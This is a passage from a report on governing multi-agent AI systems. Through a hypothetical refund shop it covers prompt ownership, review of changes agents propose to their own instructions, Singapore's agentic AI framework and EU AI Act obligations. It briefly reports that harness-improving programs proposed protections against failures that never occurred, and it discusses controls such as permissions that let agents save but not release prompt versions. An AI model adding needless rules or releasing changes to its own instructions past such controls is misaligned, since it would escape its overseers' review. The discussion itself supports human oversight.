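| Agent sponsors | Nobody | The agent's sponsor | The script, which has no agent identity |

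The shop is likely to connect the correction with the script only if it uses the central team or the contract. It could also combine measures that take less work. It could keep the policy prompt and the script in one repository, require both the compliance and payments teams to approve changes to either, and run a few orders with shipping charges through the whole system before each release. The payments team could take the calls when refunds are wrong.

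Of the six arrangements, only CODEOWNERS appears to have published measurements of its effects. Those measurements cover who reviews changes in public projects, so they are not evidence that any of the six reduces failures.

### If models need less glue, or write their own

Better models might make some of this work unnecessary. A single capable model could perhaps read the complaint, apply the rules, send the money and write to the customer, with no handoffs to maintain. Some companies expect to remove safeguards as models improve. IMDA describes a firm, Stability Solutions, whose staff screen outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The firm expects to drop this step once the agent is more reliable.

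The shop would still have reasons to keep its agents separate. As IMDA points out, a company can give each specialised agent only the tools and permissions it needs. An intake agent that reads strangers' messages shouldn't also be able to make payments, however capable it is. General ability also can't tell a model that this shop's refund limit is 200 euros, so someone has to set the limit, write it down and change it when the policy changes. A new model can also lead to new prompt text, as happened with Claude Code's word limits. There is little evidence on how much text and code companies delete when they upgrade.

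When agents edit their own instructions, organisations need a way to control which edits take effect. In Microsoft's dotnet/runtime project, people reviewed the rule that an agent had proposed. The same tools would work in the refund shop. A CODEOWNERS rule applies to a pull request whether a person or an agent wrote it. A registry needs more care, because a program can release a Langfuse prompt with a single command. The shop would have to give agents credentials that let them save a new version but not release one.

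Reviewing the proposals could become a job in itself, since an agent that suggested one change a day to each of five prompts would produce 35 a week. Some might be harmless but pointless. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which programs that improve harnesses proposed protections against kinds of failure that had never occurred. Approving such changes would clutter the prompt. They also cite evidence that the gains from continual self-improvement add up only when each round includes tests for things that used to work. The owner's most useful task may therefore be to maintain those tests and decide which passages the agent may never change, such as the refund limit.

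### Singapore's framework

Singapore published the first version of its framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026 and a revised version on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The revised framework divides responsibility inside an organisation among four groups. Senior leaders decide what the company may use agents for, limit the data they can reach and set up a process for escalating problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams define basic protections and try to break them. Employees who use the agents follow the policies and report faults. IMDA offers this division as an example, since companies differ.

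In the refund shop, at least the four teams that build agents and the platform team would count as product teams. The framework doesn't say which of them should maintain a handoff. It does warn that agents can conflict, and its example also involves refunds. A support agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent that protects revenue blocks those above a threshold. To reduce such conflicts, IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as separately. It also prefers a fixed structure to free text for messages between agents.

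IMDA also wants a central record of agent identities, with each one tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Tying an agent to a supervising agent may not identify a responsible person. If the shop tied the payment agent to its orchestrator, someone would still have to find out who is responsible for the orchestrator, and nobody is currently responsible for the orchestrator's prompt.

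The May version adds advice on managing changes, because a small change to one agent can affect others. It proposes lighter review for minor changes "such as prompt refinements" and full review for material ones, such as a new model. This is sensible for most edits, but adding Claude Code's word limits would have looked like a refinement, and so would deleting the sentence that requires the policy agent's approval before a payment.

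A case study elsewhere in the framework suggests a better way to sort changes. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. Dayos applied this to an agent's actions, but the refund shop could score prompt edits the same way. It would then need to review a one-word change to the payment rule closely, but could change the greeting in customers' emails with almost no review.

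### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and most of its duties depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A company that builds agents for its own use can be both a provider and a deployer.

The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Two of these duties bear on ownership. Under Article 17 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider's quality management system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Article 26 requires a deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone who takes the blame but lacks the authority to intervene wouldn't meet this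 requirement. Neither article specifies who should own a prompt or a script between two agents, so a company could formally comply and still overlook them.

These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the trade federation Leaseurope, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, says the amendments keep the Act's risk-based approach and mainly adjust deadlines and supervision.

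The transparency duties in Article 50 weren't part of this delay and have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt points out. They include making sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. These are probably the refund shop's main duties, because ordinary refunds aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways a deployer of someone else's system can take on a provider's legal obligations: selling it under its own brand, modifying it substantially, or repurposing it for a high-risk use. In the Act's text, the first two apply when the system is already high-risk.

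An unowned prompt could matter most when someone repurposes an agent. Suppose the refund shop had bought its intake agent from a supplier, and a personnel manager rewrote the prompt so that the agent ranked job applications instead of complaints. The shop might then be the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though nobody had changed the code. If the shop's registry recorded each prompt's purpose, as AWS recommends, an approver could compare the new prompt with the recorded purpose and consult a lawyer before releasing it.
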